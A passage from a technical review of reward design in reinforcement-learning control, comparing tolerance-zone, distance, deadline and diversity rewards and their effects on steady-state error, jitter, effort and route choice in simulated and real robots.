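A dead band is a rule for choosing actions, while zone control builds the tolerance into the objective. The controller has to bring the system into a set of acceptable states, and *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (2024) explains that all points in that set are equally good. One application is blood-glucose control, where the aim is to stay within a range. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) gives the corresponding reward for a learning agent. It is 0 inside the zone, and outside it is minus the distance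 to the zone raised to a power. With a power of 1, this is −max(0, d − ε).

An agent that uses the full width of the zone has no margin for the next disturbance. *Robust MPC with Zone Tracking* (2023) aims for a smaller zone inside the real one, which guarantees that the system reaches the real zone as long as the disturbances are bounded. The gripper could similarly return to the centre whenever it is more than 4 cm from the goal. It would then act about once every 75 steps instead of once every 100, but would seldom go beyond 5 cm.

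These controllers have a model of the system, whereas a learning agent has to discover from its rewards that it can stay still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), a primer for engineers, compares two rewards, one given for keeping all outputs within a tolerance and one equal to the negative absolute error. It describes the control learned with the tolerance reward as generally more aggressive, and prefers the absolute-error reward because it increases gradually as the agent improves.

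### Why squared distance leaves an error

In the one-step example, the quadratic rule leaves an error of 2.7 mm after the first step but only 0.25 mm after the second, so the error does not last. A lasting error needs another cause. One is an effort penalty on a system that needs constant effort to stay at the goal, such as an arm holding a weight. With squared penalties, the best policy then lets the arm sag slightly. But steady-state errors also occur without an effort penalty.

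In *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, Engel and Babuška (2014) trained a simulated one-jointed arm to lift a weight from hanging to horizontal. The reward penalised errors in angle and angular velocity, but not effort. They compared squared errors, absolute errors and the square roots of absolute errors, with 50 runs of each.

| Error in the reward | Slope at the goal | Mean steady-state error |
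|---|---|---|
| Squared | Zero | 0.142 rad (8.1°) |
| Absolute | Constant | 0.045 rad (2.6°) |
| Square root | Unlimited | 0.249 rad (14.3°) |

In a typical run, roughly the first ten of the 100 steps accounted for over 90% of the total squared penalty, compared with about 60% of the total absolute penalty. The squared reward therefore gave the agent little incentive to correct a small error that remained afterwards. Engel and Babuška also compared a policy that reached the target with one that slowed down earlier and stopped short, which reduced its velocity penalty. With discounting, the policy that stopped short had the higher return, and a longer episode would not have changed this because later errors counted for too little. Since the comparison covers only two policies, it does not show that the best possible policy stops short.

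A steeper reward slope near the goal did not always help. With the square-root reward, some runs ended with almost no error, but others kept oscillating or stopped far from the target. Engel and Babuška left the reason for future work. Learning also took longer to get going with the absolute reward than with the squared reward (a rise time of 60 seconds instead of 20).

### Cruise control and lane changes

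Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, found a similar trade-off in a simulated car that follows another at a safe distance. The car ahead drives at a constant speed, and an agent trained with DDPG chooses the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The reward penalizes spacing error, commanded acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with equal weight.

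The car settled 0.27 m from the correct distance with squared penalties and 0.0029 m away with absolute penalties. However, the absolute penalties caused large spikes in jerk along the way. In a second task, the car had to move 4 m sideways to the centre of the next lane. It ended 23 mm from the centre with squared penalties and 0.055 mm away with absolute ones. The absolute penalties again made control rougher, with larger swings in how fast the wheel angle changed.

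The 0.27 m error comes from imperfect learning rather than from the squared reward's optimum. Wang and colleagues also ran a numerical optimiser on the same squared penalties, and it left an error of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Its total penalty was 9.12, compared with 9.24 for the trained agent, so the agent came within about 1% of the best return despite its much larger error. Spacing errors are divided by 15 m before squaring, so an error of 0.27 m over all 600 steps adds only about 0.065 to the total. The absolute reward would penalise the same error much more heavily, adding 3.6 to a total of about 20.

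The jerk spikes are harder to attribute, because Wang and colleagues changed all three penalties together. An absolute penalty on jerk is the same for one change of 10 units as for ten changes of 1 unit, whereas a squared penalty is ten times larger for the single change. The spikes may come from this weaker penalty on sudden changes rather than from the absolute distance term. Training an agent with absolute distance and squared jerk penalties would help settle this. Wang and colleagues also report only a single figure per reward, with no measure of variation between runs.

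Their own remedy keeps the squared terms and adds a penalty on accumulated spacing error. One version starts accumulating after 125 steps, and the other gives errors more weight as the episode goes on. The final errors in the cruise-control task fell to 7 mm and 9 mm, with only small fluctuations in jerk. Both versions penalize small errors more and make errors late in the episode count for more.

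Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, attribute lasting (steady-state) errors in learned control to the neural network only approximating the best policy and to training stopping after a finite time. They argue that reward design alone cannot remove these errors. In their method, the policy has a second output that accumulates over time and is added to the action, much like the integral term of a classical controller. This lets the controller build up whatever constant action the goal requires. The method reduced steady-state error by up to 52% in simulated electrical systems.

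A designer can also combine a wide reward with a narrow one. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) sums two bell-shaped rewards for a drone. The wide one guides the early response, and the narrow one rewards accuracy once the drone is close. The sum is still flat exactly at the goal, but it falls off faster near the goal than the wide reward alone.

### A region reward can permit shaking

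A region reward favours stillness only if there is a penalty for moving. Without the effort penalty, the gripper at x = 0.03 earns the same reward for any action between −0.08 and 0.02, so it could move back and forth across the region at every step without losing reward.

Gillen, Ozmen and Byl (2021) show this jitter on a simulated seven-jointed arm with the −1/0 reward in *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. A trained policy brought the end of the arm into the success region, but the arm kept shaking there. After fine-tuning, the policy moved the arm into the region smoothly. Both policies earned exactly the same reward in the episodes they plot.

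The fine-tuning multiplied the return by an estimate of how many dimensions the arm's movements filled, rather than penalising effort. The multiplier favours simpler, more coordinated motion, but this could conflict with the task. On the sliding task, the average return under the original reward worsened from −22 to −41.

A distance reward penalises shaking only if it carries the fingertip away from the goal, and an arm has inertia, so rapid changes of action may hardly move it. Suppose the commanded acceleration alternates between +1 and −1 m/s² every 0.02 seconds. A gripper at the goal moves by only 0.05 mm to either side. The motor reverses 50 times a second, but −d falls by at most 0.00005 per step. With −d², the loss is smaller still. This may partly explain why the simulated human arms of Selder and colleagues trembled when trained only on distance.

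An agent may jitter just outside a very small success region. *MDP Playground* (2019) describes a test in which a point moves around a plane and the episode ends when the point comes within a given radius of the target. With small radii, agents trained with DDPG, TD3 and SAC all oscillated around the target before reaching it. The paper hypothesizes that they had not learned to slow down, and that more experience near the goal would teach them to. A larger radius shortened the episodes, but shorter episodes do not necessarily mean that the agents learned finer control.

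### How learning creates jitter

*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports jitter in a task almost identical to the one-step example. The agent sees the difference between its position and the goal, and its action shifts its position directly. There is no noise, and the ideal action equals the difference. TD3 instead learned a nearly binary policy that pushed hard in one direction or the other, making the agent oscillate around the goal. The other algorithms they tested behaved similarly. Mysore and colleagues suggest that agents learn to oscillate early in training and then get stuck in a local optimum.

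There are several explanations for why learning leads to such policies:

- **Flat values.** Shamass (2026), in *ZAPS-DA*, argues that a vehicle's inertia smooths out rapid changes of action, as in the gripper calculation above. Smooth and jittery commands with the same average lead to nearly the same next state, so the critic, the network that estimates Q-values, gives them nearly the same value. The agent then has no reason to prefer the smooth ones.
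- **Exploration noise.** During training, agents add random noise to their actions to try new things. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), some of these rapid fluctuations happen to earn high rewards, and the policy learns to reproduce them.
- **Unstable critic gradients.** The policy improves by following the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) argues that this direction can differ sharply between neighbouring states, which teaches the policy to act very differently in them.

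The last explanation has some experimental support. Changing only how the critic learns made actions about as smooth as constraining the policy directly did. The other explanations could still be true, since a critic that assigns similar values to different actions could easily have unstable gradients. When the true value is flat across actions, small estimation errors determine the gradient's direction.

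How rewarding varied actions, as SAC does, affects jitter is less clear. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, say that it makes oscillation worse. Mysore and colleagues found that SAC and PPO, perhaps because they explored more widely, tended to learn smoother policies than DDPG and TD3. The results varied by task, with SAC much smoother than DDPG on a pendulum but less smooth on the two-jointed reaching task.

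Chen and colleagues point out that researchers often overlook oscillation because they evaluate policies only by their return. For tasks with a finite set of actions, they measure oscillation as the share of steps on which the action changes. A policy can earn a high return and still score badly on this measure, as the shaking arm does.

### Penalising changes of action

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes. Designers usually keep this penalty small so that it does not interfere with the task. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* explains that the other reward terms can then outweigh it, and that the agent has to discover its effect through noisy exploration. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier findings that such penalties can even increase oscillation when the task reward is sparse.

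Mysore and colleagues put the penalty into the policy's training objective instead. Their method, CAPS, maximises

J − λ_T‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖,

where J is the usual objective, π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and s̄_t is a randomly chosen state close to s_t. The λ_T term penalises changes of action from one step to the next, and the λ_S term penalises different actions in similar states, which makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise. Because the training algorithm can calculate exactly how each network weight affects these terms, it does not have to discover their effect by trial and error.

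The CAPS paper tested its method on a real drone that had to follow a pilot's rotation-speed commands. The smoothness score weights each frequency in the motor signal by its amplitude, so a lower score means smoother control.

| Controller | Tracking error | Current | Smoothness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (PID) | 5.0°/s | 8.1 A | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller | 5.2°/s | 22.9 A | 4.3 |
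| PPO with the λ_T term only | 7.8°/s | 7.6 A | 1.10 |
| PPO with the λ_S term only | 14.9°/s | 4.6 A | 0.37 |
| PPO with CAPS | 9.3°/s | 4.9 A | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight but tracked the commands less accurately. Their rewards also differed, as Neuroflight's was more complicated and already designed to encourage smoothness. In simulation, PPO used the same tracking reward with and without CAPS, and the CAPS version again had much smoother motor signals and tracked about as well.

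Filtering the actions of a finished policy can make control worse, because the policy has not learned to control a system that includes the filter. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on their one-dimensional task. Some caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. A filter that averages past actions also adds a delay.

### Learning from smoothed actions

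Shamass avoids the delay by filtering during training. An ordinary SAC policy learns the task, and a second policy learns to imitate a smoothed version of its actions. The filter smooths each action using the actions before and after it, which is possible because they are already in memory. Only the second policy drives the vehicle, and it needs no filter.

In a driving simulator, this reduced steering jitter by a factor of 14 to 21, depending on the measure, and throttle jitter by a factor of 3 to 5, while the return fell by 6%. In a separate comparison with three training runs per method, steering jitter fell by a factor of 14.7, compared with 3.2 for the best version of CAPS. However, that version of CAPS earned a higher return and reached the destination in 86% of episodes instead of 80%.

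Removing the jitter slightly lowered the return, which suggests that some of the rapid changes were useful. The crash rate also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points across all three runs, which Shamass considers a real effect of smoothing away sudden braking. When a wider filter smoothed the throttle as strongly as the steering, the crash rate reached 39%, compared with 13% for the unsmoothed policy. In a second simulator, where the reward mildly favoured steady driving, steering jitter fell by a factor of 8 to 45 with no significant change in return, but neither test used a real vehicle.

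### Holding still on a real arm

Ahn and colleagues use only the penalty on action changes from one step to the next, and increase its weight steadily during training so that the agent can learn the task first. They show that this also limits how much actions differ between some similar states. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls their actions towards the next state's action, and so towards each other. On five simulated tasks, their method, CATS, lowered the smoothness score by 63% on average and largely preserved the return.

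*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) instead penalises changes in the rate at which the action changes, so a steady increase in the action incurs no penalty. It combines this with a penalty that keeps actions similar in states that could follow from the same earlier state.

In tests on a real Franka arm, Ahn and colleagues showed how much jitter can matter near a goal. The arm had to bring its end effector to a target and keep it within a given distance of the target for one second. All the policies used PPO with no smoothness penalty in the reward, so they differed only in the smoothing method.

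| Method | Held within 5 cm, simulation | Held within 5 cm, real arm | Held within 10 cm, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 88.5% | 1 of 36 targets | 3 of 36 |
| PPO with CAPS | 99.9% | 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| PPO with CATS | 100% | 6 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Plain PPO oscillated more on the real arm than in simulation and could not keep the end of the arm near the target. Smoothing helped a great deal at 10 cm, but success at 5 cm remained rare, so jitter was not the only obstacle to precision. The methods differed less when the arm had to place a cube on a table. PPO succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, CAPS in 6 and CATS in 5. In that task, the arm could let go of the cube at the target and did not have to hold its position afterwards.

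## How do the rewards affect speed, effort and route?

Most of the rewards described so far encourage an agent to reach its goal quickly. Suppose a walking robot starts 5 m from its goal in a six-second episode. It can walk straight there at 1 m/s and arrive after 5 seconds, or run at 2.5 m/s and arrive after 2 seconds. The table shows the total of each reward over the episode, using metres and seconds, for a very small success region.

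| Reward | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, all the time | −12.5 | −5 |
| Minimum-time | −5 | −2 |
| 0/1 region, all the time | 1 | 4 |
| Distance, last second only | 0 | 0 |

The first three rewards all favour running. A success-region reward still favours it over walking because every second saved on the way is another second inside the region. Under the last reward, walking and running score the same, since either way the robot is at the goal by the time distance starts to count.

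The rewards also differ in how they penalise a pause, for example to line up a jump. Under the distance reward, a one-second pause adds a penalty of 3 if the robot is 3 m from the goal, but only 0.3 if it is 30 cm away. Under the minimum-time reward, the penalty is 1 anywhere. If distance counts only in the last second, neither a pause nor a detour adds a penalty as long as the robot still arrives on time. The continuous distance reward penalises a detour more heavily if it leads away from the goal, as policy B's did.

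### Bang-bang control

An agent that isn't penalized for effort can usually cover a distance soonest by accelerating and then braking as hard as possible. Engineers call this bang-bang control because the actuators switch directly from one limit to the other. Suppose a stationary cart must travel 4 m along a rail and stop, and its motor can change the cart's speed by at most 4 m/s each second. The cart arrives soonest if it accelerates fully for one second, covering 2 m, and then brakes fully for one second, covering the other 2 m.

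Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, show when such behaviour is optimal. They consider systems in which the action a, a number between −1 and 1, has a linear effect on how fast the state changes. The objective is a reward for the state minus a cost c(a) for the action, added up over time. By a standard result in optimal control, Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best action at each moment maximises

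ka − c(a),

where k measures how much the action's effect on the state is worth in future reward. The solution depends on the cost:

- With no action cost, ka is a straight line, so the best action is 1 if k is positive and −1 if it is negative. This is bang-bang control.
- With c = |a|, the best action is 0 while k is between −1 and 1, and a limit otherwise. This is bang-off-bang control.
- With c = a², the best action is k/2, capped at the limits, so it changes gradually as k does.

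The first case covers any reward for the state, so distance rewards and region rewards can both lead to bang-bang control. The exception is when k is 0, because every action is then equally good. This can happen when a robot has time to spare before a deadline and will arrive on time whether it speeds up or slows down a little. Even a very small effort penalty then determines how it moves.

To see how common bang-bang behaviour is in practice, Seyde and colleagues restricted agents to the two extreme values of each action. With four learning algorithms, these agents did about as well on most simulated tasks as agents that could choose any value. The unrestricted agents also often chose extreme actions after training. On a real robot, bang-bang control can waste energy and wear out the hardware.

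### Trading time against effort

An effort penalty makes slower movement worthwhile, but under a reward that favours speed, the result depends on the penalty's weight. Goikoetxea and Palacián (2026), in *GCIMOPT*, use a cost that makes this trade-off explicit:

α × (squared control effort, added up over time) + (1 − α) × arrival time.

The cost depends only on arrival time at α = 0 and only on effort at α = 1. Neural networks are trained to imitate trajectories computed to minimise this cost.

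For the cart, let effort be the squared acceleration added up over time. The least effort needed to travel D metres in T seconds, starting and ending at rest, is 12D²/T³, as long as the motor's limits allow it. Taking twice as long therefore cuts the effort to an eighth. Minimising the combined cost gives these journeys of 4 m:

| α | Arrival time | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 s | 32 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 s | 8.5 |
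| 0.5 | 4.9 s | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 s | 0.3 |

At α = 1, the cart should take as long as the designer allows. This doesn't hold for every machine. A drone needs thrust just to stay in the air, so a very slow flight can take more effort than a faster one.

A distance penalty creates a similar trade-off. On these least-effort journeys, the accumulated distance is half the journey's length multiplied by its duration. The penalty therefore acts like a fixed penalty per second that is larger on longer journeys, so an effort weight that suits a 1 m journey may let the agent move too fast on a 5 m one.

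In Selder and colleagues' simulations of human arms, learned policies sometimes failed to strike this balance. In the pointing task, agents trained with squared distance and any of four effort penalties tended to stop short of the target. Agents trained with an effort penalty and a success bonus, but no distance term, did not move at all. With too much weight on effort, the type of failure depended on what the penalty measured. In a button-pressing task, an arm with a penalty on changes in torque never moved, while one with a penalty on joint acceleration rose but stayed straight. At moderate weights, the effort penalties mattered less, and removing them did not generally make the agents faster.

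Effort penalties can also stop an agent from exploring. Seyde and colleagues added them to sparse-reward versions of three simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs and running on four. Agents that could choose small or zero actions learned to save effort and never found the reward. Agents restricted to extreme actions solved the tasks because they could not reduce their effort.

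### Rewarding position only at a deadline

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, removed the incentive to hurry by giving a quadruped robot a deadline. The robot had six seconds to reach a target 1 to 5 m away, and its position earned reward only in the last second. During that second, the reward was

1/(1 + d²),

where d is the distance to the target in metres. The robot's observations included the time remaining. Throughout the episode, small penalties applied to joint torques, joint and foot accelerations, collisions and abrupt changes of action.

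The final reward period, one second here, has to be long enough to make the robot stop at the target in a stable position. With a shorter period, the policy learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would make a real robot fall.

Rudin and colleagues compared this final-second reward with two others. One was a continuous reward, which applied the same formula over all six seconds and divided the total by six, so the maximum was still 1. The other was velocity tracking, the usual approach for legged robots, which rewards matching a commanded speed. In the example at the start of this section, the continuous reward gives 0.40 for walking and 0.76 for running, while the final-second reward gives 1 for both.

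Each type of terrain had its own separately trained policy. The table shows the hardest version of its terrain that each policy crossed in at least 95% of simulated attempts.

| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Continuous distance | Final-second distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of a step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
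| Obstacles to walk around, length | 0.35 m | Never reached 95% | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The gap results suggest two separate benefits. Rewarding position instead of speed raised the widest gap the robot could cross from 0.15 to 0.65 m, because a robot that has to keep a constant speed can barely jump. Removing the incentive to hurry raised it further, to 1.20 m. The obstacle results fit the earlier argument about detours.

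The rewards in the last two columns differ in when they depend on distance, not in whether the target is a point or a region. The final-second reward still falls with distance, from 0.8 at 50 cm from the target to 0.5 at 1 m. This comparison comes closer than most to changing one thing at a time, but Rudin and colleagues did not tune the continuous version and give only one figure per terrain.

They argue that the penalties no longer conflict with the task under the final-second reward, because a robot that will arrive in time can reduce its effort without losing any task reward. This is nearly true, but the reward is almost flat close to the target, so stopping 10 cm short loses only 1% of it and may save some effort. The penalties must also be small enough that reaching the target is still worth the effort.

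### Did the deadline save energy?

Rudin and colleagues also measured effort as the sum of squared joint torques per metre travelled, which is related to the heat the motors lose. They had each policy walk 100 m on flat ground in simulation at a range of speeds. They controlled the final-second policy's speed by keeping its target 3 m ahead and setting its time-remaining input to a fixed value. They controlled the continuous policy's speed by changing the distance to its target.

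At low speeds, both position-based policies used less effort than velocity tracking, and at high speeds all three used similar amounts. The continuous policy did slightly better than the final-second policy at higher speeds, probably because its reward had trained it to run as fast as possible. Over 5 m on the real robot, the final-second policy again used less effort than velocity tracking at low speeds. The continuous policy was not run on the real robot because its aggressive movements could have damaged the robot.

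The energy saving is therefore measured against velocity tracking, not continuous distance. It may come partly from the gait, since a policy trained on position doesn't have to keep its body at a constant speed. The test also compares policies at matched speeds, so it leaves out the energy saved by going more slowly, which should be the main saving a deadline allows. Measuring that would require letting each policy choose its own speed over the same journey.

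### What the deadline costs

Training with the final-second reward was less stable. The critic had to predict a reward that came only at the end of an episode, and only if the robot had not fallen by then. Changing the random seed could make a training run fail. Rudin and colleagues made training more stable by collecting more data before each update and shortening episodes from 20 seconds to 6.

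The reward also gives an untrained robot little guidance, so training began with a bonus for moving toward the target. The bonus was removed once the task reward reached half its maximum, so that it could help the robot get started without affecting the final policy.

Discounting led the policy to wait and then sprint to the target at the last moment, because effort counts for less the later it occurs. With 50 steps per second and γ = 0.99, effort after four seconds counts 13% as much as effort at the start. To prevent this, Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for moving slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 50 cm from the target. This also penalises useful pauses, though much less selectively than a distance reward does, since the penalty is the same at 1 m as at 5 m.

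### Deadline rewards in later robots

Later work on legged robots also rewards position only near the end of an episode. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) and *Parkour in the Wild* (2025) do so when less than a second remains, using a reward of 1 minus half the distance. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) reward position in the last four seconds and heading in the last two. They keep each penalty 10 to 100 times smaller than the task rewards, which let them train a four-legged and a two-legged robot without extensive tuning.

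Their version restricts some of the freedom that a deadline allows. At every step, the robot earns a bonus for moving at 0.3 to 2 m/s roughly towards the goal. Going faster within that range earns no more, so the bonus doesn't encourage sprinting. The robot loses the bonus if it turns more than 60° away from the direct line, which discourages some detours. An episode also ends with a penalty if the robot moves less than 50 cm in five seconds while still more than 1 m from its goal.

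Zhang and colleagues also removed the remaining time from the policy's observations so that the robot could walk indefinitely after training. Without this input, the policy cannot adjust its speed to how much time is left.

Small energy penalties may not save much energy, even with a deadline. *ECO* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, notes that designers often keep these penalties small to protect the main task, and that they then do little to reduce excessive torque. It adds that the penalty weights have no clear physical meaning. *ECO* instead treats energy as a constraint, so the designer can set a limit directly.

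### Climbing without hurrying

The incentive to hurry can also be removed without a deadline. *APEX* (Wang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to climb onto platforms up to 0.8 m high, higher than its legs are long. The robot has to wait at the edge until its hands and leading leg have a firm hold. Training also imposed an exponentially growing penalty on contact forces above 500 N.

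When Wang and colleagues used a continuous distance reward with the same formula as Rudin and colleagues, the incentive for a fast approach conflicted with the force penalty, and the policy failed to climb safely. When they cut the force penalty to a tenth, the robot reached the top, but by jumping with its whole body, with hard impacts and very high joint torques.

Their own reward is 0 on each step where the robot beats its best progress so far, and −1 on every other step. Moving forward by 1 mm earns the same reward as moving by 10 cm, so the robot gains nothing from large, fast movements. In simulation, the resulting policy climbed successfully in 98.8% of trials, with an average peak force of 638 N. On the real robot, the body paused at the edge about a second into the climb while the leading leg moved into place.

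This comparison supports the argument about haste but doesn't isolate the effect of haste. The distance reward used only horizontal distance, while the progress reward also counted how high the robot had raised its lower body. Some of the improvement may come from this extra guidance.

### When the goal is only a waypoint

A reward for being at the goal at the end of an episode teaches a robot to stop there, which is wasteful if it then has to go somewhere else. *Prepare to Turn* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a quadruped robot with a reward given in the final seconds of each episode, then gave it a series of goals. The robot slowed to 0.09 m/s at each goal and took an average of 9.2 seconds to reach five of them.

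Their alternative, PrepTurn, trains on whole sequences. Each goal the robot reaches raises the reward for every later step, so reaching goals early increases the total reward, but the robot doesn't have to stay at them. The robot also observes the next goal in advance. It passed goals at 1.33 m/s and completed five in 6.7 seconds, with the same success rate of about 99%.

Most of this gain depended on seeing the next goal. Without that information, the policy trained with the same reward averaged 10.1 seconds, slower than the policy that stopped at every goal. You et al. also tried a reward for progress towards the current goal. The robot then passed goals at 2.10 m/s but took just as long overall, and it fell in 3.5% of episodes instead of 0.5%.

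The tolerance also affected the route. PrepTurn normally had to come within 10 cm of each goal and 5° of a given heading. You et al. trained another version with a tolerance of 50 cm and no required heading. This version cut corners and turned towards the next goal early, which reduced the average time by 14–21% on four simulated courses. On the real robot, it was faster on three of the four. You et al. measured time and speed but not energy, so the effect on effort is untested.

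### How the deadline and the tolerance set the effort

The cart example shows roughly how much effort these choices can save. The table lists the least effort needed for the same 4 m journey, again measured as squared acceleration summed over time.

| What the cart must do | Least effort |
|---|---|
| Stop at the mark as soon as possible | 32 |
| Stop at the mark within 5 s | 1.54 |
| Stop at the mark within 10 s | 0.19 |
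| Stop up to 50 cm short of the mark within 5 s | 1.18 |
| Pass the mark at any speed within 5 s | 0.38 |

The deadline has the largest effect. A 50 cm tolerance saves about a quarter of the effort at a fixed deadline, mainly because the cart travels a shorter distance. Dropping the requirement to stop saves three quarters, because the cart no longer has to brake. A success region that accepts any speed can therefore save much more effort than its size suggests, but only if the robot doesn't have to stay in the region.

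A small tolerance around the goal has little effect on the cost of a long movement. Goikoetxea and Palacián trained a simulated robot arm on trajectories that ended exactly at the goal, then counted the arm as successful once it came within 2 cm. The two larger networks averaged 0.2–0.3% below the supposedly optimal cost because the measurement stopped slightly before the arm reached the goal. This difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

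A late deadline or a wide tolerance allows low effort but doesn't encourage it. Without an effort penalty or limit, every journey that arrives on time earns the same reward, however much effort it takes. With a penalty on squared torque, the robot should spread its effort over the available time. With a penalty on absolute effort, short bursts at full power can still be optimal, as in the bang-off-bang case.

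## Does a success region make behaviour less uniform?

A success region gives an agent more ways to succeed, which allows varied behaviour but does not by itself produce it. Behaviour can vary in where the agent stops, in the route or gait it uses to get there, and between policies from separate training runs. One kind of variety does not imply another. For example, a gripper can take the same route every time but stop in many places, and ten training runs can produce ten different policies that each behave the same way every time.

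A success region has many best stopping places, whereas a distance reward has only one. Suppose the tolerance is 5 cm, a gripper starts from many directions around a mark, and its reward includes a small effort penalty. The gripper does best to stop as soon as it is inside the region, so its stopping places form a ring about 5 cm from the mark. This happens even with a deterministic policy, which always picks the same action in the same state, because the variety comes entirely from the starting positions.

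A point target leaves some freedom too, since an arm can put its fingertip exactly on the mark with its elbow bent either way.

### Two routes with equal reward

Suppose a robot can pass a table on the left or on the right. Both routes take 10 steps, and the robot then stays at the goal until step 50. On the left route, its distances from the goal add up to 10 m. The right route first leads away from the goal, so its distances add up to 15 m. The 0/1 region reward gives both routes a total of 40, while the distance reward gives the left route −10 and the right route −15.

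The routes tie under the region reward because the detour does not affect that reward. Such ties are fragile, since one extra step on the right would make the left route better. Routes can also tie under a distance reward, for example if they are mirror images. Similarly, a reward based only on position does not specify a quadruped's gait, whether the target is a point or a region.

Under the region reward, a policy that goes right with probability p earns 40 whatever p is, so always going left is just as good as mixing the routes. A deterministic policy has to pick one route. A stochastic policy can mix them but may stop doing so during training, because a few early successes on the left make the robot go left more often and get more practice on that side.

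A network's random initial weights can determine which route the policy learns, so ten training runs with different initial weights might produce five policies that go left and five that go right. Starting the robot in random places can instead create variety within one policy, which may go left from one side of the room and right from the other.

A point target does not guarantee that training runs will agree, as Engel and Babuška's results with the square-root reward showed.

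These experiments did not test how tolerance affects variety. None of them trained agents at several tolerances, kept everything else fixed and measured how much the agents' stopping places, routes or training runs differed. You et al. came close, but they also removed the heading requirement when they widened the tolerance, and did not measure variety.

### Rewarding variety directly

An entropy bonus, which SAC uses to reward varied actions, can produce variety. If the robot at the table chooses its route once and the bonus has weight α, the best policy picks each route with a probability proportional to exp(return/α). Under the region reward, the robot takes each route half the time. Under the distance reward with α = 1, the left route's return is 5 higher, which makes that route e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely, so the robot goes right in only 0.7% of episodes.

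Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, introduced SMERL, a method that rewards an agent for learning several distinct solutions. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the method draws a number z from a small set. The policy receives z as an extra input, which stays the same throughout the episode.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to guess z from the states the agent visits.
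3. The agent earns a bonus of log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct z, and p is the probability of guessing it by chance.
4. The bonus applies only if the episode's return is within a chosen margin of the best return that ordinary SAC achieved.

With five values of z, the bonus is zero when the discriminator does no better than chance and log 5 ≈ 1.6 when it identifies z with certainty. The agent therefore benefits from behaving differently for each z, but only while it still does the task well.

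Kumar and colleagues first tested SMERL on a point that moves across an empty square to a goal. SMERL's six policies took distinct paths, while nearly all of SAC's paths were straight, even though SAC had the same extra input and an entropy bonus. The discriminator's bonus produced the variety that the extra input made possible.

The reward in this test was the negative distance to the goal, which favours the straight path. The experiment therefore does not show how varied SAC's paths would be under a region reward. SMERL's margin is a tolerance on the return, not on position.

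### When something blocks the usual route

Variety can be useful if the environment changes after training. Kumar and colleagues trained three simulated robots without disturbances, then tested them with an obstacle, a push on one joint or a temporary motor failure. A two-legged "cheetah" had to reach a position, and the other two robots had to move at a given speed. SMERL ran each of its five policies once and kept the one with the highest return.

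Across three training runs, SMERL was at least as robust as SAC in all nine combinations of robot and disturbance. Giving SAC five policies usually helped too, but not as much. The comparison between SMERL and five-policy SAC is the most informative, because both methods could choose among five policies but only SMERL rewarded them for being different. Leaving the diversity bonus on regardless of the return gave less consistent results. All methods failed most tests when the disturbance was large.

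The table shows the returns of SMERL's five cheetah policies under pushes of different strength, from a single training run. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Push | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |

Policy 5 was the best without a push but the second worst with a push of 300. The obstacle results were more mixed. For the cheetah, policy 5 remained the best at every obstacle height, so having other policies to choose from made no difference in that run. For one of the other robots, the policy that was best without an obstacle scored 500 at an obstacle height of 0.4, while another policy scored 614.

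Kumar and colleagues expect SMERL to cope with a change if the best behaviour afterwards was already nearly optimal during training and still works in the same way. The reward affects which behaviours meet this condition. Suppose SMERL's margin is 10% and someone blocks the left side of the table. Under the region reward, the right route was as good as the left one, so SMERL could have learned it. Under the distance reward, the right route's return of −15 is below the margin's limit of −11.

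Some methods that train for diversity compare where episodes end, and others compare whole paths. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best diversity objective depends on how the task defines success. It matches a different objective to each of three definitions: being at the goal at an exact time, reaching it within a time window, and spending as much time there as possible. The theory treats goals as single states, so it does not cover tolerance around a goal.

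### Correcting only what matters

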